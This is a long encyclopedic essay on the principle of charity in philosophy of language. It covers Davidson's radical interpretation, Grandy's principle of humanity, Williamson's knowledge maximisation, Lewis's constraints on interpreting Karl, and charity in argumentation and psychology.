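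Davidson sometimes described charity as maximising agreement between speaker and interpreter, but he came to prefer "optimising", and the ketch example shows why. Suppose the companion who calls a ketch a yawl is looking at it from half a mile away in haze, and yesterday, in sunshine, he called a ketch a ketch. An interpreter who wanted as much agreement as possible could make him right both times by deciding that his word "yawl" means a yawl in good light and a ketch in haze. Nobody would accept this, because haze explains why a man might misjudge where the rear mast stands, but not why he would have such a peculiar word.

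Agreement therefore matters more where error would be harder to explain. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson wrote that the interpreter should interpret the speaker as being right as far as possible, subject to simplicity, her guesses about the effects of his upbringing, and what she knows about how people go wrong. In his 1984 collection of essays, he explained that the aim was understanding, which requires the right sort of agreement, and admitted that this sort is hard to specify. This moves his principle towards the rival principle of humanity, under which the interpreter considers what anyone in the speaker's position would believe. It also makes the rule harder to apply, because counting agreements is easier than judging which mistakes are understandable.

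### Starting from preferences

A speaker either holds a sentence true or does not, but beliefs and desires vary in strength. Davidson later expanded the evidence to include preferences between sentences. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes the interpreter's evidence as what sentences a speaker "holds true, or prefers true, in what circumstances". Kurt might, for example, prefer "Es regnet nicht" to be true rather than "Es regnet". Davidson hoped to use such preferences to work out meanings, degrees of belief and strengths of desire together, in what he called a unified theory.

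Davidson took the idea from decision theory, which he had worked on at Stanford in the 1950s. Decision theorists explain a choice by how likely the person thinks each outcome is and how much she wants it. Someone who can observe only the choice has to work out both, just as an interpreter has to work out both belief and meaning. Frank Ramsey had found a solution in 1926, and Lepore and Ludwig report that Davidson rediscovered it before learning of Ramsey's work. Suppose a woman would rather have a bicycle than a book and does not care how a coin lands. One gamble gives her the bicycle on heads and the book on tails, and another gives her the reverse. If she does not mind which gamble she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Once we know that, her choices among other gambles on the coin show how much she wants various things, and we can use the strengths of those desires to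 work out her other degrees of belief.

Ramsey's method works only if she understands the gambles, and a radical interpreter cannot explain a gamble to Kurt. Davidson turned instead to Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which people rank propositions by how much they would like them to be true. He replaced the propositions with sentences that the interpreter does not yet understand. Her work again has three stages:

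1. From Kurt's preferences among simple and compound sentences, she identifies an expression that means "not both". She can define "not", "and" and "or" from it; "not both p and p", for instance, amounts to "not p".
2. From his preferences among sentences and their compounds, she works out how desirable he finds the truth of each sentence and how likely he thinks it.
3. She observes which changes in his surroundings raise or lower these likelihoods, and assigns truth conditions accordingly.

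The arithmetic of the second stage is simple. Let D(s) be how desirable Kurt finds the truth of a sentence s, and P(s) how likely he thinks it. A sentence that is bound to be true, such as "Either it is raining or it is not", brings no news, so we give it a desirability of zero. Since s and its negation cover every possibility, their desirabilities, weighted by their likelihoods, must also come to zero:

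P(s) × D(s) + (1 − P(s)) × D(not s) = 0

Rearranging gives the likelihood in terms of desirability alone:

P(s) = D(not s) / (D(not s) − D(s))

If Kurt's preferences give "Es regnet" a desirability of −3 and its negation +1, then P, the probability he gives the sentence, is 1/(1 + 3), or one quarter. The interpreter still does not know that the sentence is about rain. She learns this when rain starts to fall and P rises almost to one. To draw that conclusion she relies on correspondence, as she did with Kurt's simple acceptance of the sentence.

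The unified theory thus gives the interpreter richer evidence, but the interpreter still needs charity. The theory also relies more on coherence, because Kurt's preferences must be orderly enough to measure. If he preferred a first sentence to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, no set of numbers could represent his preferences. Even orderly preferences do not always determine the numbers uniquely in Jeffrey's system, so they can leave some choices to the interpreter.

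### Why Davidson thought charity was not optional

Davidson wrote in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that "charity is forced on us". In *Radical Interpretation* he argued that if we cannot find in a creature's behaviour a set of beliefs that are largely consistent and true by our standards, we have no reason to think that it has beliefs or is saying anything. He did not base the principle on a high opinion of human intelligence, which might turn out to be wrong.

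His argument depends on what it takes to identify a mistake. To interpret the man with the elephant gun as believing that there is an elephant in his refrigerator, the interpreter has to credit him with many true beliefs: that this is a refrigerator, that it has an inside, that elephants are large animals, that guns can stop them. If he thinks elephants are a kind of cheese, he doesn't hold the startling belief she first attributed to him. If he has no true beliefs about elephants at all, she has no reason to think his belief is about elephants. A person must have many true beliefs about a subject to be wrong about it, so an interpreter who finds almost nothing but error has no grounds for saying what the errors are about.

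Coherence has a similar defence. If a man accepted "p" and "not p" equally readily and drew no conclusions from either, nothing in his behaviour would distinguish believing p from not believing it, so he would not hold conflicting beliefs. Davidson accepted that people are sometimes irrational. A man may light a cigarette despite judging that he should stop smoking, but we can see this as weakness of will only if we already see him as having reasons and usually acting on them.

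Critics have questioned what "most" means in the claim that most of a speaker's beliefs must be true. Jackman's man with exactly three dogs has endlessly many true beliefs about how many dogs he has, and the man with the gun has as many false beliefs about what is in the refrigerator: that it is larger than a cat, larger than a dog, and so on. If both totals are infinite, it is unclear what a majority would be. Davidson conceded in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983) that there is probably no useful way to count beliefs, and suggested instead a presumption in favour of any belief that coheres with a significant mass of the others. This concession does little to weaken his position, because the elephant argument requires only that each false belief depend on some true ones for its subject matter. But the resulting claim is weaker than "most beliefs are true" seemed to be, since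 the true beliefs that a mistake depends on may be quite dull.

### From agreement to truth

An interpreter judges the speaker by her own beliefs, so charity alone guarantees only that the two agree, and they might share their mistakes. To address this problem, Davidson imagined an omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world and about what causes Kurt to accept his sentences. She uses the same method as any other interpreter and so finds that Kurt mostly agrees with her. Since all her beliefs are true, most of Kurt's must be true as well.

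Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton, in *Davidson's Theism?* (1985), asked what follows if no such interpreter exists. Davidson could answer that a silent onlooker would not change what Kurt believes, so if his beliefs would be mostly true with her there, they are mostly true without her. A more serious problem is that the example does not establish that she could interpret him. If most of Kurt's beliefs were false, her usual method might fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson came to regret the example and stopped using it.

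His other argument starts from the claim that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. If rain regularly causes Kurt to accept "Es regnet", the sentence and the belief are about rain, and he is usually right. He can be wrong on a particular occasion, as when he mistakes a sprinkler for rain, but not as a rule, because a different regular cause would have given him a different belief. Davidson concluded that massive error about one's surroundings is impossible.

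Suppose that Kurt's brain has always been in a tank, where a machine supplies it with signals. Some state of the machine, rather than rain, makes him accept "Es regnet". On Davidson's principle, the sentence is about that state, and Kurt is right about it. Ludwig states the general consequence that a creature in the same internal condition but a radically different environment would have radically different thoughts. This rules out massive error, but someone who worried that most of his beliefs were false now has to wonder what they are about. Lepore and Ludwig add that even if our beliefs are mostly true, it does not follow that we are justified in holding them, because truth is not enough for justification.

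The argument also needs a way to identify which cause of Kurt's sentence matters. Reflected light and signals in his nerves come between the rain and the sentence, and earlier causes stretch back indefinitely. Davidson later tried to identify the relevant cause by adding a second creature that responds to the same object, an approach he called triangulation.

### Does every believer have to be interpretable?

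All these arguments draw a conclusion about belief from what an interpreter must do. In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis objects that the conclusion follows only with the further premise that, for any being with thoughts, some possible interpreter could work out its beliefs from everything it would do in any circumstances. A comfortable chair must feel good to sit in, but it does not follow that feeling good to sit in is part of being a chair. Similarly, the fact that a speaker must be largely right to be interpreted does not show that a believer must be largely right.

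Ellis illustrates the gap with a philosopher who thinks that beliefs are private objects passing before the mind. She could accept every step of Davidson's procedure, because an interpreter who cannot see these objects must assume consistency and agreement. But she would add that the interpreter's difficulties do not determine what the objects are. McGinn took a similar position in a later paper, *Radical Interpretation and Epistemology* (1986). He thought that a person who systematically refused to let experience shape his beliefs was possible, even though no one could interpret him. Ellis also gives the case of someone so determined to conceal his thoughts that he would die rather than reveal them.

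Davidson replied that meaning and belief are public. A speaker who wants to be understood cannot systematically deceive others about which sentences he holds true, and what a fully informed interpreter could learn about his meanings and beliefs is all there is to learn. This has some force for meaning, since people learn words by watching others use them, and it is hard to see how a word's meaning could depend on something no observer could discover. Beliefs need a separate argument, because a creature might have them without talking to anyone. Davidson denied that this is possible, but Ellis finds that his arguments already assume that beliefs are open to interpretation. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson admitted that he did not know how to prove one of the steps. Ellis does not conclude that the premise is false, and notes that William Child finds support for it in Wittgenstein. Someone who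 accepts the premise can still use much of Davidson's argument, but needs a reason for it that does not come from radical interpretation.

### Is the evidence enough?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore doubted whether radical interpretation is possible even for ordinary human speakers. In *Is Radical Interpretation Possible?* (1994), they argued that people who learn a new language rely on far more than the evidence Davidson allows. A child may be born ready to learn certain kinds of language, and a field linguist knows a great deal about human beings and other human languages. Their success therefore gives no reason to think that someone with only Davidson's evidence would succeed, or that the principles such a person would need are essential to language.

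Davidson had already said, in *The Structure and Content of Truth* (1990), that he was not trying to explain how people actually come to understand each other. He wrote that we know interpretation is possible, and that the philosophical question is what makes it possible. This answers the complaint that he had described children and linguists badly, but not the other complaint, because the interpretation we know to be possible is done by people who have all that background knowledge.

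Ludwig raises a similar doubt by considering rival theories. An interpreter could correlate "Gavagai" with rabbits or with Quine's rabbit parts. She could also correlate a sentence with some standing condition that she would normally leave in the background. Two interpreters who made such choices systematically could arrive at very different theories that fit the same behaviour. Davidson thought this no more troubling than the existence of two temperature scales. If one person says that it is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and another that it is 10 degrees Celsius, they do not disagree, because the numbers are only a way to keep track of the temperature.

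The comparison works because numbers have more structure than the temperatures they measure, so some features of the numbers are arbitrary. Ludwig points out that an interpreter would likewise have to suppose that her own language has more structure than the speaker's. But she is a speaker too, and someone who shares her language may interpret her. The two languages are then equally structured, and the supposition is false. If an interpreter could assume that other people notice and care about much the same things as she does, rabbits would be a better guess than rabbit parts. But that assumption would bring back the knowledge of human beings that Fodor and Lepore thought indispensable, and Davidson's evidence from observed behaviour would no longer be sufficient by itself.

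### A conceptual truth or an empirical one?

Davidson believed that anyone who understands what beliefs are can see that charity holds. On his view, an interpreter can withdraw any particular belief she has attributed, but she cannot give up the principle and continue to interpret. Lepore and Ludwig trace this to his general method, which treats whatever an interpreter must assume to succeed as part of the nature of meaning and belief. If the method is sound, charity is a conceptual truth, and a creature with mostly false beliefs about its surroundings is as impossible as a married bachelor. The doubts about whether every believer can be interpreted, and about whether the evidence is sufficient, are therefore also doubts about whether charity is a conceptual truth.

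Two papers from 2006 develop an alternative. Kathrin Glüer's *The Status of Charity I* considers whether charity might be necessary and yet knowable only through experience. On a widely held view, water is necessarily H₂O, but chemists had to discover this because reflecting on the word "water" could not reveal it. Charity might similarly determine meaning without being part of our concept of meaning. Peter Pagin's companion paper, *The Status of Charity II*, connects charity with probability and simplicity. Kurt's case illustrates the connection. If "Es regnet" means that it is raining, his eyesight and his knowledge of German explain why he accepts it in the rain. If it means that it is snowing, we also have to explain why rain always looks like snow to him. The charitable theory is simpler because it needs one fewer explanation, and scientists also prefer simpler theories.

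This gives charity a more modest defence, one that does not require every possible believer to be interpretable. It also answers McGinn, since an interpreter who assumes error must explain it. But Davidson could not use this form of charity against someone who doubts whether our beliefs are mostly true, because the evidence for it would consist of beliefs already in doubt. The strength of that evidence would also vary from case to case. We have good evidence that people with working eyes are usually right about the weather, but we would need new evidence before assuming the same of a speaker who had acquired his sentences in some other way.

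## The principle of humanity and other rivals to charity

Richard Grandy introduced the principle of humanity in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), and argued for it with a case in which an interpreter who maximized the number of truths a speaker says would pick out the wrong man. Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man at the party who is drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul cannot see him.

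An interpreter who wants Paul's statement to be true will decide that he is talking about the man in the garden. This can't be right, because Paul doesn't know that man exists. Grandy's interpreter asks what she would have thought and said in Paul's place. She would have had no thoughts about the man in the garden, but she might easily have taken the water for a martini, and might have misjudged a stranger's profession from his looks. She concludes that Paul is talking about the man in front of him and is wrong about him.

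Distinguishing the man Paul has in mind from the man his sentence is about could defend truth-counting in some versions of the case, but not in all of them. If the phrase "the man with a martini" fits only the man in the garden, perhaps the sentence is about him even though Paul has the other man in mind. But in a version that Siantonas gives, the man in view also has a martini. The phrase then fits both men, and the only reason left for choosing the one in the garden is that it would make Paul right.

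### Interpreting other people by analogy with ourselves

Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter attributes to a speaker the beliefs and desires that she herself would have in his circumstances, including the understandable mistakes. Grandy defended the principle on practical grounds, since he thought we translate other people's words mainly to predict what they will do. We would predict best if we knew their beliefs and desires, but those are what we are trying to find out. We know how our own beliefs and desires fit together, so we can use ourselves as a model.

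Siantonas illustrates this with a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but believes he will look clumsy. We know how much a first dance matters at a wedding, so we expect him to dance. If another translation said that he wants to dance with an abacus, and believes that doing so will halve the number of shots Leeds United take at goal, we would have no idea what to expect from him. Grandy considered such a translation useless, and called his principle "a pragmatic constraint" on translation. He left open whether a useless translation must also be incorrect.

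Under the principle of humanity, a false belief doesn't count against an interpretation if the interpreter would have made the same mistake, but a true belief does if the speaker had no way of acquiring it. Simply counting true beliefs gives the wrong result in both cases. Timothy Williamson pointed out that a rule of maximising truth would favour an interpretation on which Stone Age people assented to many truths of quantum mechanics, if their grammar allowed it. The principle of humanity rules out that interpretation because nobody in the Stone Age could have thought of quantum mechanics.

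Grandy directed the party case at Quine, but Siantonas doubts that Quine ever recommended counting truths, since Quine's linguist tries only to avoid attributing absurd mistakes. The case is a stronger objection to Wilson's rule. It is a weak objection to Davidson's mature view, because under Davidson's principle of correspondence the interpreter already assumes that Paul is responding to the man in front of him.

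The belief that the earth is flat is a better test of the difference between Grandy and Davidson. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson questioned whether anyone had really held it, since a person so wrong about the earth might not be thinking about the earth at all. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against several philosophers who did hold it, and that the belief was reasonable until people had evidence such as the different stars visible from distant places. The principle of humanity supports Siantonas, because we too would probably have believed that the earth was flat if we had only ever seen level ground and had heard no argument to the contrary.

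### Counting knowledge instead of truths

Grandy appealed to causes to explain why Paul could not be talking about the philosopher in the garden. We assume that people have beliefs only about things that have affected them in some way, and the philosopher had not affected Paul. But Paul's remark had many causes besides the man in front of him, including the barman who filled the glass and the lamp that lit the room. Williamson complained that a purely causal theory cannot give an informative account of which of these connections determine what a speaker is talking about. He proposed that a connection matters when it gives the speaker a way of knowing about the thing. His version of charity, knowledge maximisation, favours the interpretation on which the speaker knows the most.

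*Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (McGlynn 2012) examines the case Williamson used to support this rule. In it, Emanuel wrongly believes that he can tell a person's character and life history from her face. He looks at Celia, a stranger standing a few feet away, and makes detailed judgements about her. They are all false of Celia but, by coincidence, all true of Elsie, whom Emanuel has never seen or heard of.

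Suppose he makes ten of these judgements and also judges, "She is standing in front of me." If "she" refers to Elsie, ten of the eleven judgements are true, but they are lucky guesses, so Emanuel knows none of them. If "she" refers to Celia, only the last judgement is true, but he knows it because he can see her. Knowledge maximisation therefore gives the right answer, Celia. The principle of humanity gives the same answer, since anyone who shared Emanuel's confidence about faces and was looking at Celia would form opinions about Celia.

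McGlynn changes one detail so that Emanuel sees Celia in a mirror. She is no longer standing in front of him, so his one true judgement about her becomes false. He is still talking about Celia, but he no longer knows anything on either interpretation.

| Rule | Celia stands in front of Emanuel | Emanuel sees Celia in a mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Count truths | Elsie, by 10 to 1 | Elsie, by 10 to 0 |
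| Principle of humanity | Celia | Celia |
| Count knowledge | Celia, by 1 to 0 | No verdict, 0 to 0 |

The mirror case works only if Emanuel makes no other judgements about what he sees. If he also noticed that Celia had brown hair, he would know this even from her reflection. McGlynn therefore offers a second case without this restriction. Jane is in a trial of a hallucinogenic drug and seems to see several people in her cubicle. Only one of them, Helen, is real. Jane keeps her attention on Helen and correctly judges that "she" has freckles and green eyes. But Jane knows that the drug causes hallucinations, so she has good reason to distrust her eyes, and she could easily have been looking at one of the imaginary people. McGlynn concludes that Jane knows none of these things about Helen, although she is clearly talking about her.

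Williamson could reply that it is enough for Jane's view of Helen to be the kind of connection that would give her knowledge in other circumstances. He had said something similar about M. G. F. Martin's case of a person who looks at two identical objects and thinks of just one of them, "That is pink." McGlynn has no counterexample to this weaker rule, but argues that adopting it means giving up much of what Williamson wanted. Williamson hoped to show that beliefs by their nature tend to be knowledge, and so tend to be true, which would answer philosophers who doubt our everyday judgements about mountains or other people's minds. If a belief needs only a connection that *could* provide knowledge, most of our beliefs might still not be knowledge.

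Knowledge maximisation also gives little guidance about beliefs that are bound to be mistaken. If an ancient astronomer was wrong about the stars on every plausible interpretation, there is no knowledge to count, though some mistakes would have been far more natural for him than others. Siantonas tries to combine the strengths of both approaches by choosing the interpretation on which the speaker is best *disposed* to know. Jane is using her eyes, which normally give her knowledge, though they don't on this occasion.

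These rules also differ from Davidson's, which made the brain in a tank right about the state of its machine. Colin McGinn, who found this incredible, proposed that an interpreter should first work out what experiences the brain has and then assume that it trusts them. On his view, a brain that seems to see something round and red in front of it falsely believes that something round and red is there. Siantonas's rule also attributes many false beliefs to the brain, and so does the principle of humanity, since we would believe the same things if we had the same experiences. This is the more natural interpretation, but anyone who accepts it gives up Davidson's argument that we could not be massively mistaken ourselves.

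### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) gives a fuller account of what an interpretation has to satisfy. It has the same title as Davidson's paper but addresses a different problem. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, whereas Lewis's knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and his history, including each movement he makes, the light that reaches his eyes, the particles in his body, and what he would do in other circumstances. Nobody could collect all this evidence, but Lewis was asking how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes, desires and means, not how we find out what he thinks.

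The interpreter has to produce three lists. One gives Karl's beliefs and desires in our language, another gives them in Karl's language, and the last gives the truth conditions of Karl's sentences. Lewis proposed six constraints on these lists:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, with allowance for his evidence and training |
| Rationalisation | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he behaves |
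| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to utter sentences only when they are true, and expect this of each other |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the truth conditions of his sentences |
| Manifestation | Unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy, the sentences he is disposed to utter express what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

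For example, suppose the interpreter decides that "Ionlay!" is true when a lion is present. Truthfulness then requires Karl to want not to utter "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present, to believe that one is present when he hears someone else utter it, and to believe that other people have the same wish and respond in the same way. Rationalisation requires Karl, at any given moment, to take whichever available action best satisfies his desires according to his beliefs.

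Lewis's constraint of charity includes much of what Grandy wanted. A crude version would attribute our own beliefs to Karl, but Lewis thought it more charitable to recognise that Karl's life may have given him good reason to believe something false. On his improved version, there must be a single method M of drawing conclusions from evidence, and a single set of basic values V, such that:

M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs  
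M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs  
V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires  
V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

The first two lines mean that Karl believes roughly what we would believe if we had his evidence. The last two apply the same idea to desires. The match is only approximate because training affects how people reason and what they value. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to beware of hasty generalisations, or to like raw eel.

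This version solves the puzzle about the fly that hovers around rabbits, because Lewis's interpreter does not need to know in advance what the speaker believes about flies. The physical facts include every occasion on which the speaker saw the fly near a rabbit, and the interpreter can work out what anyone would have concluded from those occasions. The principle of humanity therefore need not be circular, although this version does not help a real linguist, who has no such record.

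Lewis's constraints also give a reason to doubt McGinn's uncharitable reading of Kurt, on which Kurt must want an umbrella in dry weather. Lewis applied charity to desires as well as beliefs, so such an odd desire counts against the reading unless something in Kurt's life explains it. Lewis's main complaint was that Davidson gave too much weight to language as evidence of belief, and too little to other behaviour and to the conventions people follow when they talk to each other. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour first, treating speech like any other movement, and only then work out what his sentences mean.

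Lewis also had a different reason for thinking that believers must satisfy the constraints. He took them from common sense, which he regarded as a theory of persons that defines "belief", "desire" and "meaning" by how they are normally connected. Something counts as a system of beliefs only if it roughly fits this theory. The claim that nearly all human beings have such a system is empirical, but so well confirmed that we take it for granted. Lewis therefore did not have to argue, as Davidson did, from what an interpreter must assume to what a believer must be like. But his argument depends on common sense being such a theory, and on his six constraints stating it correctly.

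He was less confident that the constraints always give a single answer. He accepted that Quine's examples show that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what individual words refer to. He also accepted that there may be several equally good compromises when no interpretation fits every constraint perfectly. But he denied that two interpretations could fit all the constraints perfectly and still differ on Karl's beliefs, desires or truth conditions. He wrote that a proof to the contrary would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He presented this as an article of faith, and it gives someone who shares Quine's doubts no reason to abandon them.

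### What a speaker ought to believe and what we would believe

Lewis appealed both to what Karl ought to believe and to what we would have believed in his place, without separating the two standards. Daniel Dennett separated them in *Mid-Term Examination*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Under a normative principle, we attribute to a creature the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its circumstances, while under a projective principle we attribute those "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". The principle of humanity is projective, whereas charity is normative because an interpreter who applies it presumes that the speaker is right and rational.

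Both kinds of principle give the same answer about Paul, who has good reason to think that the man in front of him is drinking a martini. They can disagree about a man who watches a fair coin land heads five times and then bets heavily on tails. He ought to believe that heads and tails are still equally likely. But an interpreter who has sometimes felt that tails was due after a run of heads will attribute that mistaken belief to him, and it would explain his bet. The projective principle does better here because it allows for bad reasoning as well as bad luck and missing evidence.

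The advantage disappears if the interpreter is a statistician who has never been tempted by this mistake. When she imagines watching the coin, she does not expect tails, so she has no reason to attribute that expectation to the gambler. This illustrates the main objection to the principle of humanity, that it makes the interpreter's own psychology the standard for interpreting all minds. Two interpreters with different habits of thought could reach different conclusions about the same speaker, and both might fail to understand a creature very unlike themselves. A bat, for example, finds its way by listening for echoes, and it is unclear what a person should imagine when she asks what she would believe in its place.

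Lewis anticipated a similar complaint, that our view of what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion. He replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a good answer about normative standards, because an interpreter has to judge what is reasonable by some standard and can only use one she accepts. It does not help the statistician, whose standards are correct but who wrongly assumes that other people reason as she does.

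The statistician can correct that mistake by learning how other people reason. Thagard and Nisbett, a philosopher and a psychologist, distinguished five strengths of charity. The middle one forbids us to judge people irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing. If psychologists have found that many people expect tails after a run of heads, the statistician has such an account and can attribute this error to the gambler, although she would never make it herself. Likewise, an interpreter of a colour-blind speaker can allow for which colours he can distinguish. But each correction makes the interpreter rely less on imagining herself in the speaker's place and more on a theory of how such people think. With enough corrections, the principle of humanity would no longer depend on the interpreter's psychology, but she would also lose the shortcut that made it attractive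 to Grandy.

A defender could instead limit what the principle claims. If it is only practical advice for predicting people, as Grandy's argument suggests, then an interpreter who cannot make sense of a creature has found a case where the method fails, and should not conclude that the creature has no beliefs. McGinn took this view of his own rule, since he allowed that there could be believers whom no one could interpret. Someone who, like Lewis, wants the constraints to determine what a creature believes cannot give this answer.

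In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) revised his account in a way that offers such a person another answer. He had originally asked which interpretation best fits Karl alone, but he now held that the interpreter should look for the scheme that best fits Karl's kind as a whole and then apply it to Karl. He compared Karl to a defective pocket calculator. In a working calculator of the same model, a certain physical state stores the number 6099241494 in a particular register. The defective one can enter that state too, but without the usual effects. Lewis thought we would rightly say that the number is in its register, because that state stores the number in calculators of that model generally. Similarly, Karl may desire fame because he is in the state that is the desire for fame in other people, even if nothing he does would lead us to attribute that desire to him.

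On this revised account, an unusual person no longer has to make sense on his own, and the interpreter compares him with others of his kind rather than with herself. She still has to decide which kind he belongs to. Karl is a human being, but he may also belong to a smaller group whose brains work differently, and the best scheme for that group might attribute different beliefs to him. Lewis accepted that what Karl believes may be indeterminate in such a case. A language model would be even harder to classify, because it has no species or childhood to compare with the interpreter's.

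## Four assumptions about a speaker, and what happens when they conflict

In everyday conversation, people interpret speakers of their own language while knowing far less about them than Lewis's interpreter knew about Karl. A popular list gives four things that they can assume:

1. The speaker uses words in the ordinary way.
2. The speaker says true things.
3. The speaker argues validly, so that his conclusions follow from his premises.
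4. The speaker says something interesting.

The list circulates in reference works and online discussions without a named author. People who repeat it credit unnamed philosophers writing after Quine, and warn that the assumptions can conflict. Some conclude that charity is a matter of taste, and others that the choice between the assumptions depends on the goal of the conversation. Somebody probably compiled the list from separate sources, because each assumption has its own literature. Wilson turned the assumption of truth into a count of true statements, and Davidson made it a condition of understanding anyone.

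### Ordinary use and Mrs Malaprop

When a neighbour says "rabbit", we normally take him to mean what we mean by "rabbit". Quine treated this as a rule of translation that we follow within our own language without noticing, and he thought we should sometimes break it. In a passage that Trudy Govier quotes in *A New Approach to Charity*, he asked whether we must always match a neighbour's words with the same words in our own mouths, and answered, "Certainly not". His examples included "cool" and "square". A man who calls his uncle "square" means that his uncle is old-fashioned.

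Davidson thought such departures happen all the time. The title of *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a play by Richard Sheridan, who uses the phrase when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her listeners understand her easily. The usual meaning of her words is absurd, so they notice that something is wrong, and the similar sounds lead them to the words she wanted.

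Davidson explained this by distinguishing two theories a listener has. Her prior theory is how she is prepared in advance to interpret the speaker, and her passing theory is how she actually interprets what the speaker says. In the listener's prior theory, "epitaph" means an inscription on a tomb, but in her passing theory it means "epithet". Mrs Malaprop expected people to take it that way all along, so her passing theory matches the listener's and communication succeeds, even though their prior theories differed.

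The listener has to reinterpret more than one sentence. If "epitaph" now means epithet, she must also be ready to interpret "That was a cruel epitaph" and "No epitaph is longer than a word", and to see what follows from each. A passing theory therefore has the form of a theory for a whole language, although the listener may use it only once.

The two people share the passing theory, which neither of them learned in advance, but they may not share what they had learned before the conversation. Davidson therefore concluded that "there is no such thing as a language", if a language is the shared set of learned rules that many philosophers and linguists had described.

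A critic can reply that Mrs Malaprop meant epithets but her words still meant epitaphs. Davidson's answer depends on his notion of first meaning, which is what a listener has to grasp before she can work out anything further, such as a metaphor. Suppose Mrs Malaprop were being sarcastic about somebody's prose. Her listeners would have to understand that she meant an arrangement of epithets before they could recognize the sarcasm, so on that occasion this meaning serves as the literal one. But before that, they needed the dictionary meaning to notice that it made no sense. Davidson's examples show that a listener can drop the assumption of ordinary use, but also that she usually has to start from it to discover that she should drop it.

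Davidson denied that speakers can mean whatever they like. In Lewis Carroll's story, Humpty Dumpty says "glory" and claims to mean "a nice knockdown argument". He fails because he knows that Alice has no way to interpret him like that. When a critic compared the philosopher Keith Donnellan to Humpty Dumpty, Donnellan remarked that he could end his reply with "There's glory for you" and readers would understand. Davidson agreed, because by then readers had the clues they needed. He accepted that where there are no special clues, as when we order a coffee or direct a taxi driver we have never met, we can do no better than rely on standard usage.

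### Repairing other people's arguments

People rarely state every premise of an argument. If someone says, "Socrates is human, so he is mortal," we supply the premise that all humans are mortal. The assumption of validity gives us a reason to look for a missing premise, but it doesn't determine which one to add. Any argument becomes valid if we add the premise that its conclusion is true whenever its stated premises are, so an interpreter who cared only about validity would never find a bad inference.

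Writers on informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, have therefore looked for a more selective rule. In his textbook, Michael Scriven advised readers to reinterpret a faulty passage slightly, so that it means what "a sensible person would be more likely to have really meant". Lander University's *The Principle of Charity in Philosophy* reports the objection that this can turn a poor argument into an acceptable one, and so mistranslate it. Govier preferred a moderate charity, under which an interpreter may presume that someone who argues is *trying* to give good reasons, because that is what arguing is, but this doesn't justify presuming that he has succeeded.

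Stevens, in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, explains why people want something stronger. Charity protects a good reason that someone has expressed badly, and objections to the best version of an argument are more likely to reveal a flaw in the whole line of thought. Charity also gives the other person a fair hearing, but it can deprive him of one if the interpreter replaces his argument with one she likes better. He then no longer recognises the argument as his own, and he may seem ungrateful if he protests.

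Marcin Lewiński identified a further difficulty, which he called the paradox of charity. Suppose one person argues that penguins fly and another objects that they don't. If we interpret "fly" charitably, so that it includes swimming, the objector seems to have misunderstood a simple remark. Charity to either person can make the other look worse, and the principle does not determine who should receive it.

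In 2023, Jakub Pruś and Piotr Sikora proposed a dialectical principle of charity, with a four-step procedure in which the interpreter talks to the arguer about what he may have meant. They thought the usual principle too rigid, because it has the interpreter assume that her own view is true and leaves less room for the two people to test their beliefs against each other. Asking clearly helps when the arguer is there to answer, but Stevens points out that he may be unable to put his argument any better. The interpreter also has to notice that another reading is possible before she can ask about it, and Stevens thinks uncharitable people mostly fail to notice.

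Cuevas Alvear and Jiménez (2025), in *Dialectic, Argumentation and the Principle of Charity*, defend Davidson's principle against both complaints. They accept that we cannot use it to choose between opposing claims in a debate, but argue that we need it to disagree at all. In the dispute about penguins, the objector contradicts the arguer only if both mean penguins by "penguins" and flying by "fly", and we need a good deal of charity to establish that. This is a convincing defence of charity as a condition of disagreement, but it leaves open how much an interpreter should repair an argument once she knows what its words mean.

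### Evidence that people reason badly

Psychologists have tested whether people usually reason well. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, used their results to argue that charity should be only a default, which evidence about how people actually think can override. They described three kinds of error:

- **Small samples.** One hospital has about 15 births a day and another about 45. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people think an unusual proportion of boys is no more likely at the smaller hospital. In fact, if boys and girls are equally likely, boys will make up more than 60 per cent of births on about 15 days in every 100 at the smaller hospital, and on about 7 at the larger.
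- **Weak evidence.** People predicted extremely high grades for a student with very high intelligence scores, and equally high grades for a student with a very good sense of humour. They did not themselves believe that humour and grades are closely connected.
- **Unrepresentative cases.** People who read about one squalid case of life on welfare thought worse of welfare recipients in general. The effect was just as large when the researchers had told them that the case was highly unusual.

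The prediction about grades is especially hard for a charitable interpreter to explain. She cannot explain it by saying that the subjects had different beliefs about humour, because their own beliefs did not support the prediction.

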